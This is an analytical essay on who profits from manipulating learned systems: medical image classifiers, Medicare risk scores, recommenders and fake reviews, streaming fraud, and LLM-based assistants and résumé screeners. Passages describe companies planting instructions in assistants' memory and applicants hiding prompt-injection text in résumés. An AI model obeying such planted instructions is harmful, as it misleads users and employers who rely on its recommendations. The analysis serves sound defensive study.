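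Many parties could gain by altering a medical model's result. A dermatologist paid per procedure earns more if moles look malignant. A drug company benefits if tumours look smaller after treatment. An insurer that must cover eye surgery whenever a model confirms disease saves money if mild cases look healthy. Some may act to help a patient, such as a doctor who is sure the patient needs a painkiller and words the record to satisfy an insurer's risk model. But these interests conflict, so having many possible attackers also offers protection. An insurer loses money when a dermatologist bills for unnecessary procedures, so it has both the motive and the money to check his claims.

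### Tests on clinical models

For the preprint, Finlayson and colleagues trained three image classifiers to recognise diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. They then attacked each model either by changing every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see or by pasting a conspicuous patch onto it. The table gives the share of images that each model still classified correctly.

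| Images | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, attacker has the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, attacker has only a similar model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, attacker has only a similar model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The "similar model" had the same design as the target, which helped the attacker. The researchers considered this realistic because most medical image classifiers of the time were adapted from a few public networks. But they had built all the targets themselves, and they pushed every image towards the wrong answer, even though a dishonest dermatologist would not benefit from making cancers look harmless. The 2018 experiments showed that such models were exploitable, which researchers no longer doubt. Work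 on the attacks continues. For example, *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates the changes on the diseased part of the image and aims to fool models other than the one used to develop the attack.

In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for a security audit. The agents had to write the code for three attacks and a check on the model's probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 runs, at total costs of $12 and $8. GPT-4o succeeded in 11 of 18, at a cost of $27. An outsider would not have the model file or the instructions, so the test is weak evidence about breaking into a hospital's systems. It does suggest that an agent can now write the code for these attacks, which once required programming skill, for about a dollar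 per run.

Half of the tests used models that predict which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. Nobody has an obvious way to profit from a wrong prediction by these models, so making attacks easier does little to attract attackers to them.

### Changing the record

The 2019 article says that sophisticated attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context", but describes simpler manipulation as extremely common. One example is upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one performed. Some anaesthetists exaggerate how long patients were under anaesthesia. The Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors treating patients with obesity not to use the code for metabolic syndrome, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It suggested listing the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure, so the codes on the revised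 claim are all accurate.

People inside the system can therefore get the decision they want by choosing a code, a phrase or a picture. This is easier than making invisible changes to pixels, and the decision is worth just as much. Whether the learned component is the target depends on the case. Inventing an operation would deceive a human reviewer too. Replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" in a patient's notes would make no difference to a doctor, so anyone who does it to lower a risk score is evading a model. The metabolic syndrome advice falls in between, since a fixed rule could refuse the claim as easily as a learned model could.

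Finlayson and colleagues expected technical attacks to begin once insurers checked their inputs better. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a classifier calls it malignant. A cheat would first send a picture of another patient's mole. The insurer could respond by comparing each picture with the patient's earlier ones and with everyone else's, because skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Making invisible changes to the patient's own picture would then become worthwhile, since the patient would still be recognisable.

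These image frauds are hypothetical. The real offender in the preprint, a Florida dermatologist who received 22 years in prison, performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures without needing to alter an image. Since the preprint, image generators have also become able to produce a convincing picture of a mole that belongs to nobody. Such a picture would pass a search for duplicates but might fail a comparison with the patient's earlier photographs, if any exist.

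A camera could also store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, so that investigators could detect later changes. The fingerprint would not expose a doctor who photographs the wrong mole or sticks a patterned patch on the lens, but it does the patient no harm. Hardening the classifier against attacks would make it less accurate, and even when no one is attacking it, an error may mean a missed cancer.

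### Payment by predicted risk

The best-documented manipulation of a fitted model in healthcare involves insurance payments rather than images. Medicare is the US public insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. In 2025, 55% of those eligible had chosen a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the plan a yearly amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score that predicts the cost of the member's care. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, calculates the score by adding up published weights for age, sex and recorded diagnoses. The weights come from a regression on past claims, so the formula is a simple learned component.

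MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives a 2022 example in which a plan received $8,010 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, or $11,630 if someone also recorded that he had vascular disease. Among the 20 most common conditions, each diagnosis adds about $3,400 a year on average. Plans know the weight given to each diagnosis, and they add diagnoses by searching old medical records, assessing members' health at home, and paying some medical groups a share of the premium.

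A new diagnosis can be a correction, an exaggeration or a lie, and the formula pays the same for all three. Studies cited by MedPAC show how hard it is to tell them apart. In records sent to CMS, obesity was 96% more common among plan members than in traditional Medicare, and moderate kidney disease was 56% more common. Yet after adjusting for age and sex, laboratory tests and medical records showed that neither condition was more common among plan members. Either plans record these conditions too often, or doctors in traditional Medicare, who are mostly paid per procedure, record them too rarely. The government overpays in both cases because it fitted the formula's weights to traditional Medicare's records.

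CMS has responded by dropping or reweighting the conditions that are easiest to inflate. The most aggressive plans recorded angina, a kind of chest pain, 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare did, and CMS dropped it from the formula. Plans also tended to record diabetes with complications where traditional Medicare recorded it without them, so CMS gave every form of diabetes the same weight. The drawback is that a plan no longer earns more for a member whose diabetes really is worse.

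### How much the extra diagnoses cost

MedPAC projects that in 2026 Medicare Advantage members' risk scores will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The law requires CMS to cut all plans' scores by at least 5.9%, which still leaves them about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion. MedPAC puts the total overpayment at $76 billion, but most of it arises because plans attract people who cost less than their scores predict, which can happen without any manipulation of records.

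The industry disputes this. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for the Better Medicare Alliance, which promotes the scheme, cites an analysis by CMS officials that found a difference of only 1.5% to 2%, "compared to 10% previously estimated by MedPAC". The comparison is misleading because the officials' figure is what remains after the 5.9% cut, as Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) explain in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*. It should be compared with MedPAC's 4%. At MedPAC's rate, a difference of 1.5% to 2% would still mean $8 billion to $11 billion a year.

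The officials had applied the newest formula to records from 2022, before plans had a reason to adapt to it, so Adler and colleagues think the result probably overstates how well the formula works. MedPAC's method also has a weakness, because it assumes that people of the same age, sex and circumstances are equally ill in both programmes. The new formula still seems to have helped, since the gap in scores fell from 17% in 2023 to 14% in 2024, the first year CMS used it.

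Plans still have an incentive to record more diagnoses. CMS (2026) expected the trend in coding alone to raise plans' scores by 2.45% in 2027. For that year it will ignore most diagnoses that plans find by searching records but cannot link to a particular visit, though a plan that finds the right visit can still submit the diagnosis. According to Fiedler (2026), unlinked diagnoses raised scores by about 1.8% in 2021, and CMS seems to assume that plans will recover only a few of them by other means.

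CMS could also cut scores by more than the legal minimum, but never has. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) calls the minimum sufficient, although some commenters on the draft wanted a larger cut for the plans that code most heavily. A uniform cut penalizes plans that add few extra codes. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding raised scores by less than the cut, while coding at eight companies exceeded traditional Medicare's by more than 20%. Heavy coders can spend the extra money on benefits that attract members from other plans.

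### When the records retrain the formula

CMS fits the weights to traditional Medicare data, so plans cannot poison the formula directly through their own records, but the formula also never adjusts to the way plans code. CMS has said it intends to base the weights on plans' records, which would create training feedback because plans' coding would then affect the weights.

Suppose two plans each have 500 members with a serious form of a disease, which adds $4,000 a year to the cost of care, and 500 with a mild form, which adds $1,000. Both plans record only the serious cases, and CMS pays about $4,000 a year for each recorded diagnosis. Plan A then starts recording its mild cases and collects an extra $2 million. When CMS refits the formula, it pays only about $3,000 per diagnosis, the average added cost for the 1,500 members now recorded with it. Total payments again match total costs, but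 plan A still gets about $750,000 a year more than at the start, and plan B gets about $750,000 less. (Both figures include a small cut in the base payment, which had been covering the mild cases.) Plan B's obvious response is to record its mild cases too.

Refitting the weights would therefore limit the government's loss without removing each plan's incentive to code heavily. Carlin, Feldman and Jung (2026) tried this with data from 2016 to 2022 in *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data*. Weights fitted to plans' records gave plan members scores 8.9% lower on average than weights fitted to traditional Medicare. Heavier coding explains part of this difference, but plans also manage care differently, so the 8.9% does not measure overpayment.

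Coding habits may already be spreading to the data that CMS does use. Recorded morbid obesity in traditional Medicare rose by 53%, about twice the increase suggested by a national health survey. Carlin and colleagues suggest that doctors may have carried over habits from private plans, or responded to newer payment schemes in traditional Medicare. When CMS refitted its weights on 2023 and 2024 data, it found that the weights had changed mainly because of heavier coding in traditional Medicare.

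The same exercise showed how a few patients can distort a weight. About 56,000 people had extremely high spending on skin substitutes, products that cover wounds. Their bills helped raise the weight for skin conditions by 42.9%. With the price of the products cut by 90%, as a new rule required, the weight rose by only 9.5%. The effect on the skin weight resembles poisoning, though whoever sent those bills presumably wanted the payments and wasn't trying to change the formula. Average scores hardly changed. CMS kept the old weights for 2027 to give plans more time to adjust to the last revision.

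### AI in coding and claim review

AI makes it cheaper to look for diagnoses. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity*, by the American health policy research organisation KFF, reports that plans search members' medical records, sometimes with AI tools, and that the diagnoses they add raise payments for one in six members, or nearly six million people at 2025 enrolment. This figure covers all record searches, so it does not show how many of the diagnoses AI found.

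Software can make it profitable for a plan to search every member's records for diagnoses to add. Suppose a trained coder costs $34 per member and each added diagnosis brings the plan $3,400. The search breaks even if one member in 100 has something to add. If software does the same work for 34 cents, one in 10,000 is enough. Plans would defend the software on the grounds that it can find real conditions a doctor forgot to record, but it also finds doubtful ones. The government's main audit checks only a small sample of members in each contract, according to *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage*.

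Hospitals and clinics want the highest payment a record will support, and the insurers that pay them have built machine learning systems to find codes it doesn't support. A company that runs Medicare Advantage plans receives more from the government when its members look sicker, but it also pays more when a hospital's bill makes them look sicker. It therefore has a reason to buy both software that finds more codes to report and software that finds unsupported codes in hospital bills.

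Insurers have to tell clinics whether they will pay a claim, so a billing department can notice which combinations of codes succeed. Finlayson and colleagues warned that a program could automate the search for these combinations. *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (2025) uses a generative adversarial network, a technique for producing realistic fakes, against a claim-fraud detector. This research attack is not evidence that clinics do the same. Detection could also weaken without anyone planning it. If thousands of clinics buy software that suggests the same profitable codes, a detector that learns from their claims will come to treat those codes as normal.

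### A forecast of bed demand

Outsiders have almost nothing to gain from manipulating a hospital's internal forecast of how many beds it will need next week, even though the forecast may use the same patient records as Medicare's formula and a more complicated algorithm. A criminal who has broken into the hospital's network could make the forecast wrong, but he would earn more from ransomware. He also could not reuse the attack on another hospital, which would have a different model.

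The people with a stake in a hospital's bed forecast work in the hospital. A ward manager who wants more nurses might delay recording discharges so that the ward looks full. If the forecast then says 430 beds and patients fill only 400, her colleagues see the error within days, and the model's next training round includes the true number. A planner can also overrule a forecast that looks odd. Later costs don't reveal whether a diagnosis added to a Medicare record was accurate, because a member who costs less than predicted may simply have had a healthy year.

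The hospital can therefore reasonably leave the forecast unprotected against attacks and should spend the money on making it accurate. That would change if a health authority began to distribute funds according to each hospital's predicted demand. Even with the same model and data, every hospital would then have a reason to exaggerate its demand.

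## Recommendation and ranking

Recommendation and ranking systems use data from strangers, whereas a hospital's bed forecast uses records that its own staff enter. An online shop ranks products by what customers click, buy and rate. A music service ranks songs by what listeners play, and a search engine ranks pages by their text and by links from other sites. Anyone can open an account or publish a page, and sellers, musicians and website owners usually earn more when they rank higher.

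### How a few fake profiles lift a product

*A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra, 2020) describes collaborative filtering as the mainstream of research on recommenders. The method assumes that people who liked the same things in the past will continue to like the same things. Suppose a shop wants to recommend headphones to a customer, Ann. It finds the customers whose past ratings are most like hers and averages their ratings of each pair she has not tried. Pair A averages 3.8 stars and pair B averages 3.0 from only four ratings, so the shop recommends A.

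The maker of B then opens three accounts. Each one gives B five stars and rates some popular products close to their published averages, so that it resembles an ordinary customer. B's average becomes (4 × 3 + 3 × 5)/7, or 3.86, and the shop recommends B to Ann. It will probably recommend B to many other people too, because the three accounts resemble anyone with ordinary tastes.

If B had started with 400 ratings instead of four, its maker would have needed 267 accounts, so new and obscure products take the fewest accounts to promote. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) mentions that an attacker can make fake profiles harder to detect by giving the product one star less than the maximum. With four-star ratings, however, the maker of B would need 17 accounts instead of three.

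Clicks are easier to fake than ratings. *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a common fraud on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Groups of accounts click on popular products and on one poor product, so the recommender shows the poor product to people interested in the popular ones. *Large-scale Fake Click Detection for E-commerce Recommendation Systems* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the same fraud. Yu and one co-author list Alibaba as an affiliation, so they are well placed to know that it happens. Both papers are about detecting the fraud, so they are weaker evidence that it makes money.

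### The market for fake reviews

The best evidence on money comes from Amazon. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. In 2020 they found about 23 of these groups on an average day, with some 16,000 members each. A recruit searches Amazon for words that the seller supplies, buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price through PayPal. Sellers avoid sending a direct link because it might reveal the arrangement. The searches may also help the product rank for those words.

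Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, and Amazon takes 8% of each sale. To get a review, the seller refunds the recruited reviewer $25 and pays about $2.40 in sales tax and PayPal fees, but receives $23 from Amazon. Including the cost of the product, the review costs the seller about $19.40. Each genuine sale earns $8, so the seller recovers that cost after about 2.4 extra sales. If a better product costs $20 to make and sells at the same price, its seller needs about 8.1 extra sales. Buying reviews therefore suits cheaply made goods, although this calculation omits the risk that Amazon bans the seller.

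The researchers followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. New ratings rose by about 0.11 stars on average, then fell back within two to four weeks. The products moved up in search results, with their position number dropping by about a third, which would take a product from 90th place to 60th. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, but that is weak evidence that the reviews worked, because each recruit's purchase counts as a sale and many sellers cut prices or bought advertising at the same time.

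A better test comes from mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. He and colleagues compared 74 products whose sellers happened to start recruiting reviewers around then, and so gained few reviews, with similar products whose sellers had recruited at other times. Recruits presumably bought both kinds of product, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the reviews.

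The products that kept their reviews ended up with a sales rank number about 31% lower, where a lower number means more sales. The paper's figure of 45.5% is how much higher the number was for products that lost their reviews. Because so few products lost them, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 45%. The purge also coincided with the first American lockdowns, which changed what people bought. The analysis removes changes that affected all products equally, but not a sudden rise in demand for one kind of product.

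Amazon deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, so it could recognise many of the fakes. But the deleted reviews had been online for more than 100 days on average, and most campaigns lasted less than a month. After the recruiting stopped, sales fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that buyers felt deceived, but the products kept their higher search rankings for at least two months.

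He and colleagues expect few sellers to buy bad reviews of a rival's product. A seller who did so would have to pay the rival's full price for the product, and the customers who turned away would spread out among many other sellers.

### Fake plays

Streaming services pay for plays, so a musician can earn money from a song that no human hears. A service typically puts a share of its revenue into a pool and divides the pool according to each song's share of all plays.

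From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, exploited the way music streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool. The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), quotes a calculation he emailed to himself in October 2017. He had 1,040 accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, they would earn $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Each account would bring in about $95 a month, many times the price of a subscription, because it would play music day and night.

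Smith was mainly short of songs, because too many plays on one song attracted the streaming services' attention. From 2018 an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a week, and he spread the plays among them so that no single song stood out. His total was still conspicuous. In April 2023 his songs had 81 million plays from family plans on YouTube Music, while Taylor Swift's whole catalogue had 9.3 million, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026). Adding up plays by owner might have exposed him much sooner than checking each song, although he used hundreds of invented artist names. A distributor and a streaming service accused him in 2018 and 2019, but he denied everything and carried on.

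Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On October 6 a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to give up nearly $8.1 million. Prosecutors had asked for 46 months, according to MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about*. This was the first federal criminal case of its kind in the United States. Complete Music Update reports few cases elsewhere, though a Danish court convicted a man of a similar fraud in 2024. If a fraudster thinks he has a one in 20 chance of being caught and would then receive the same penalty as Smith, his expected penalty is about $400,000 and four weeks in prison, against an income of $8 million.

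The streaming services lost little, because they would have paid out the same pool anyway and Smith bought subscriptions. Other musicians bore the loss. Smith's lawyers argued that the harm to each artist was negligible, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*. If so, no single victim had much reason to investigate.

### Pages written for search engines

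Website owners have tried to mislead search engines for decades. They write their own pages and can set up other sites that link to them. By 2010 researchers were treating pages built to mislead search engines as a problem of learning under attack, alongside spam and intrusion. Online shops have search engines too, and *Online E-Commerce Fraud* describes merchants who use fake visits and purchases to raise their products in the results.

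Many website owners who write for search engines are strategic users. An owner who adds a clear title and answers the questions people search for will rank higher, and readers benefit too. An owner who fills a page with popular but unrelated search terms also ranks higher, but readers do not benefit. A search engine cannot always distinguish the two kinds of page, because both owners choose their words to rank higher.

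### Assistants that recommend

An assistant built on a language model may read a dozen pages and then name one or two products. Being named is probably worth more than ranking tenth in search results, so site owners have begun to write for assistants as well.

Some companies have tried to change what an AI assistant remembers. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites and in emails. The button opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button.

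Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 legitimate businesses in fields such as finance, health and law. One of them sold security products. Free tools generate the buttons, so F, the fixed cost of finding a trick that works, is close to zero.

These figures count attempts and do not show how many readers clicked or whether any assistant changed its advice. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier. It also sells security software and its own assistant, so it has an interest in the subject. The practice is probably more common than the count suggests, because a search of email links would miss buttons that appear only on websites.

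Owners can also influence an assistant with ordinary text. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that varied prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive phrases, and found large and predictable shifts in what AI shopping agents chose. The paper estimates the dollar value of a persuasive phrase by raising the price of a product that carries it until the assistant no longer prefers that product.

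Another study that it cites found that crafted pages could make commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competing ones. As more sellers did this, assistants recommended all the products less often, presumably because each seller was discrediting the others' products. The sellers would all be better off if none of them did it, but each one gains by doing it when the others don't.

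### What counts as an attack on a recommender

Raff and colleagues note that the survey by Deldjoo and colleagues documents no practical attack on a recommender "in the wild". But sellers were already buying fake reviews in Facebook groups with thousands of members when the survey came out.

The survey contains no real cases partly because of how it collected its papers. It searched for the term "adversarial recommend" and reviewed 74 articles, many of which concern mathematically calculated changes to a model's inputs or settings. People who study fraud in shops tend to write about "fake clicks" or "fake reviews", so such a search would miss much of their work. The lack of real cases in the survey is therefore weak evidence about what happens in shops.

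The rest of the explanation is a matter of definition. Raff and colleagues required their own cases to have a real setting and an intention to do harm, and the fake clicks on Taobao meet both conditions. But they also excluded attacks that people carried out entirely by hand, which would rule out paid reviewers.

A more useful test is whether the trick would still pay if the learned component were not there.

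| Manipulation | Would it pay without the learned component? | Attack on the learned component? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clicks that link a poor product to popular ones | No. Shoppers never see the clicks. | Yes, by poisoning |
| Paid five-star reviews | Partly. Shoppers read the reviews, and the ranking also uses them. | Partly |
| Fake plays for royalties | Yes. The service pays for plays, whatever it recommends. | Not on the recommender |
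| Instructions planted in an assistant's memory | No. The text is aimed at the assistant. | Yes, by evasion |
| Carefully worded product descriptions | Partly. Good wording also persuades people. | Only if the wording would not sway a person |

Paid reviews are the hardest to classify. Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He (2021), in *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work*, say that Amazon's search ranking takes ratings into account, so the reviews mislead it. But when sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, sales fell although the products kept their places in search results. Proserpio and colleagues infer that worse reviews, not lower visibility, drove buyers away. Much of a fake review's value therefore seems to come from its effect on the people who read it.

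Smith's fake plays inflated his songs' play counts. He did not need a recommender to find listeners, because his own accounts played the songs, and a popular song would have attracted attention. If the services used learned fraud detectors, spreading the plays over many songs was evasion of those detectors, not an attack on the recommender.

Microsoft calls the planted instructions poisoning, but they fit the definition of evasion better because they change the text an assistant reads later, not the data its developers train it on. To undo the attack, a user can delete the false memory in the assistant's settings, whereas a poisoned model needs retraining.

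Product descriptions are hard to judge from the text alone. *E-GEO* (2025) tests ways of rewriting a description so that a language model ranks the product higher, including rewrites that must leave the facts unchanged. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tests claims of increasing strength, from "Formulated with dermatologist input" to a partnership with a Stanford laboratory and a 97% recommendation rate. If those claims were false, they would also deceive people, and ordinary advertising law would apply.

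*GEO-Bench* (2026) uses a language model to look for text meant to influence an AI ranking rather than inform a buyer. But its simulated attacker must write snippets that read as natural product copy and contain no instructions. The intent behind such snippets is hard to detect, so a platform may do better to check whether their claims are true.

### Why some recommenders attract manipulators

Ranking attracts manipulators even though each success is worth little. Smith earned half a cent per fake play, and a seller in the example above earns $8 on an extra sale. Neither attack is scalable in Herley's sense, since every review costs about $19 and every account needs a subscription. Both can still be profitable because each review or account can earn more than it costs, and anyone can supply more of them. The buttons that Microsoft found are scalable, since one button works on every visitor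 who clicks it.

Attackers also get good feedback on outcomes. A seller can look up his product's place in the search results whenever he likes, and he can ask an assistant which product it recommends. The simulated attacker in *GEO-Bench* learns its product's rank after each attempt and then rewrites its text. Personalised results make useful feedback harder to get, because the seller can't see the results his customers see.

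Training feedback can make a manipulation last. Suppose 100 fake clicks get a lamp into the suggestions beside a popular desk, and 1,000 real customers click on it out of curiosity. When the recommender retrains, ten of every 11 clicks on the lamp are genuine, and removing the fake ones hardly changes its place. This resembles the bank whose high interest rates cause the defaults it predicted. A defender has to catch the fake clicks before the real ones arrive, and Amazon's delay in deleting reviews suggests this is difficult. Amazon may also feel less urgency because it collects its commission even when the buyer is a paid reviewer.

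Some recommenders lack most of these attractions. A film service that buys its films for a fixed fee chooses its own catalogue, and a studio earns nothing extra that year if fake accounts watch its film. The studio might hope for a better price next time, but the service can check the accounts before it negotiates. A video site that lets anyone upload and pays for each view gives every uploader a reason to fake views, though its algorithm may be similar.

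An author could in principle manipulate a public library's book recommender by borrowing his own novel repeatedly. But if authors earned ten cents per loan, 50 extra loans would bring him only $5, and he would need several library cards to look like several readers.

Raff and colleagues expect people not to attack internal models that never interact with customers. That holds for a program that suggests old reports to a company's staff, because the staff wrote the reports. But suppliers have reason to manipulate an internal assistant that compares them for the finance department, since they write the pages it reads and a single recommendation could win one of them a contract worth millions.

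## Judging a new application before it is attacked

A company can foresee that suppliers will try to influence its purchasing assistant, even if no supplier has tried yet. To do so, it needs to know more about money, people and procedures than about the model. Seven questions cover the factors discussed so far.

| Question | Answer that can rule the application out | Effect of other answers |
|---|---|---|
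| Who gains from a changed decision, and how much? | Nobody who can affect the model's inputs gains anything, including amusement or revenge. | A bigger gain, or more people who want it, raises concern. |
| Can they keep the gain? | The deployer can always take it back. This rules out thieves but not pranksters. | Slow or partial recovery raises concern. |
| Does one method work on many targets? | None | Reuse spreads the cost of finding the method. |
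| Can the attacker see the result? | None | Quick, detailed answers make a method cheaper to find. |
| Can outsiders shape the training data? | None | Access increases the damage and makes it last longer. |
| What stands between the model's output and the consequence? | Somebody checks every case, and the same trick would not fool that person. | Partial checks lower the gain. |
| Is there an easier route that ignores the model? | Yes, and it pays as well. This rules out attacks on the model but not the loss. | A harder or riskier alternative leaves the model as the target. |

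The questions about keeping and reusing a gain come from Herley, and the two questions about feedback come from Barreno, Nelson and their colleagues. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the layers around a model, and Raff and colleagues emphasize easier routes for attackers. Nobody seems to have tested the seven questions together.

The questions about gain come first because anyone who knows the business can answer them without seeing the model. The question about easier routes comes last because answering it requires knowing how hard the model is to mislead, which depends on the other answers. The answers about reuse, feedback and training data cannot rule an application out as a target. For example, sellers buy Amazon reviews even though each one costs about $19 and promotes only one product.

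### One zero can cancel the rest

Scoring each answer from 0 to 5 and adding up the results can be misleading, because an application can get a high total even when attackers have nothing to gain. Suppose a free app names plants from photographs. It answers at once, it retrains on its users' pictures, and one trick would work on every copy. No person checks the answers, and there is no other way to change them. The app scores 25 out of 35, with zeros only for the gain and for keeping it. A bank's payment fraud model might get 5 for the gain, 3 for keeping it, 4 for reuse, 5 for feedback, 2 for training data, 2 for the lack of other checks, and 1 for the lack of easier routes, since scammers can deceive the customer instead. Its total is 22, so the sum wrongly ranks the plant app as the likelier target.

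A zero should cancel the other scores only on questions where the table gives an answer that can rule the application out. Multiplying all seven scores would correctly give the plant app zero, but it would also give zero to a spam filter that never retrains, and spammers attack those filters.

A score of zero must also account for attackers' motives other than money. Microsoft's chatbot Tay would have scored zero if its developers had counted only financial gain. Someone might train the plant app to label a politician's portrait as a thistle for fun, and the app's owner would have to decide whether that matters.

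### Screening job applications

Suppose an employer gets 300 applications for a job and lets a language model choose the 20 that a recruiter will read.

**Gain.** Suppose a job application has a 2% chance of leading to an interview, one interview in eight leads to a job, and the job is worth $8,000 more to the applicant than her alternative. The application is then worth $20. A trick that raises the chance of an interview to 3% adds $10 per application, or $500 over 50, for perhaps 15 minutes' work.

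Employers seldom withdraw an interview once it has taken place. An employer that notices the trick can reject the applicant, but she loses only one of her 50 applications. An applicant who invents a qualification, however, could lose the job later.

**Reuse.** The same résumé goes to every employer, and other applicants can copy the trick for nothing.

Résumé screening gives applicants poor feedback. Most hear nothing or get a standard rejection. They can test a résumé on a public chatbot, but can't tell whether the employer's system works the same way.

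**Training data.** One applicant has almost no influence here, unless the employer retrains on its own past choices.

Other checks limit what an applicant can gain by tricking a résumé-screening model. A recruiter reads the résumés it selects and someone interviews the applicants, so a trick the recruiter misses can get an applicant an interview but seldom a job.

An applicant has easier options than attacking the model. She can reword her résumé to match the advertisement, which is legal and carries no risk, and a chatbot will do it in a minute. She can also lie outright.

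None of these answers rules out the application. They suggest that many ordinary applicants will try to influence the model, mostly by open rewording, and that a minority will hide something from the recruiter. Since applicants cannot measure what works, they will probably copy simple tricks from each other.

### Hidden text in résumés

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), in which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés collected by the recruitment company hireEZ. They looked for text that software can extract but a reader cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. Their detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Manual checks suggested that 86% of its findings were real, which lowers the figure to about 0.9%.

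Zhang and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because the detector may miss some cases. They checked 100 résumés that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But even if 2% of the passed résumés contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would include none of them 13% of the time, so the true share could be two or three times their estimate.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid skills, work experience or phrases from the job advertisement, and contained no instructions to a model. Most of the others used plain commands, and none used the strings of characters that researchers optimise to mislead a particular model. This fits the expectation that attacks would be simple, copied tricks.

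Applicants hid text in résumés before language models were used to screen them. In the longer of the two datasets, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés had hidden text in each half-year from 2019 to 2023, when the likely target was keyword search. Schneier (2023), in *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font*, doubted that it helped people get jobs, since somebody would eventually notice the missing skills. The share of résumés with hidden text in this dataset reached about 1.2% in 2024, then returned to its old level, at 0.67%, in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious, although their abstract emphasises the recent increase. The number of résumés with hidden text may still be growing, because people send more applications.

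Other figures vary widely. The hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). The staffing company ManpowerGroup found hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scanned with AI, but told The Independent that the share across all its résumés was probably in single digits. In Greenhouse's own survey, 41% of American job seekers admitted to using hidden text or similar tricks (Fortune, 2025).

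The 41% and the 1% can both be right, because the first is a share of job seekers and the second is a share of résumés. If 41% of job seekers each tried the trick in one application out of 40, about 1% of applications would contain it. Some respondents may also have counted ordinary keywords as a trick. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, presents the survey as evidence of an arms race in *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), so the 41% needs more caution than the measured 1%.

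It is harder to tell whether hidden text works. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. When the applicants were equally good, adding one sentence of praise to a résumé moved it up 4.2 places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. An explicit order to rank the applicant above everyone else moved the résumé up 4.1 places with DeepSeek and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. The gains shrank as more applicants did the same, and with DeepSeek they almost vanished once about 80% had done so.

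That fits a competition for a fixed number of places, where each applicant gains by adding the text while few others do, but all end up roughly where they started once everybody does. The experiment covered one job and two models that are no longer among the strongest, and it did not include a recruiter. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text they found had influenced any application.

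*ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on defences, cites what is evidently Zhang and colleagues' study as reporting that false qualifications can work more reliably than commands, because many systems sort a résumé into fields before scoring it. Zhang and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis. It is plausible, since a list of skills survives the sorting and a command may not, but the citation in *ResumeShield* is not a separate finding.

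One graduate told reporters that she got one interview from about 60 job applications, then six from about 30 after she added hidden prompts. The difference is too large to be luck alone, but reporters look for striking stories, and she may have changed something else. Recruiters have rejected other applicants after finding the hidden text, and one recruiter does so almost every week.

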